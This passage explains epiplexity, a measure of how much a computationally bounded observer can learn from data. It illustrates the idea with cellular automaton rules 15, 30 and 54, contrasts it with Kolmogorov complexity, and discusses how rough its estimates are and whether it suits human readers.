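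| Rule | What the models learned | Remaining randomness | Estimated epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Almost perfect predictions, quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Nothing | High | Low |
| 54 | Better predictions as training continued | Medium | High |

Kolmogorov complexity does not distinguish the three cases. A program given the first row needs only the 8 bits for the rule, the number 48 and a short loop to produce the final row, so the conditional complexity is about equally low for all three. Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so 48 steps only move the pattern along the row. Rule 54 produces patterns that an observer can partly predict without following every step, and the models kept learning more about them.

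The results depend on the choice of observer. Running a rule 48 times on 64 cells takes only 3,072 updates, far less computation than training or running a language model. If the observer could use any program within the time limit, the best one would run the rule itself, and both the epiplexity and the remaining randomness would be low for all three rules. The estimates differ because Finzi and colleagues searched only among trained neural networks, as searching all programs is not feasible. The estimates are also rough. They can be read off a training curve as the area between the curve and its final level. This usually gives a figure several times larger than a more rigorous method does, though the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

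Gauderis and colleagues suggest that epiplexity may suit human readers better than standard complexity, since people have limited computing power too. But researchers would have to estimate it for people, who may learn different things from a neural network. A high value means that there is a lot to learn from the data, not that the data are easy to explain. For rule 54, an explanation could give the 8-bit rule, which is exact but takes 3,072 steps to apply, or a much longer account of the patterns it produces, which gives a rough prediction quickly. The rule is better by description length, but a person who has to predict the final row in a few seconds would be better off with the longer account.
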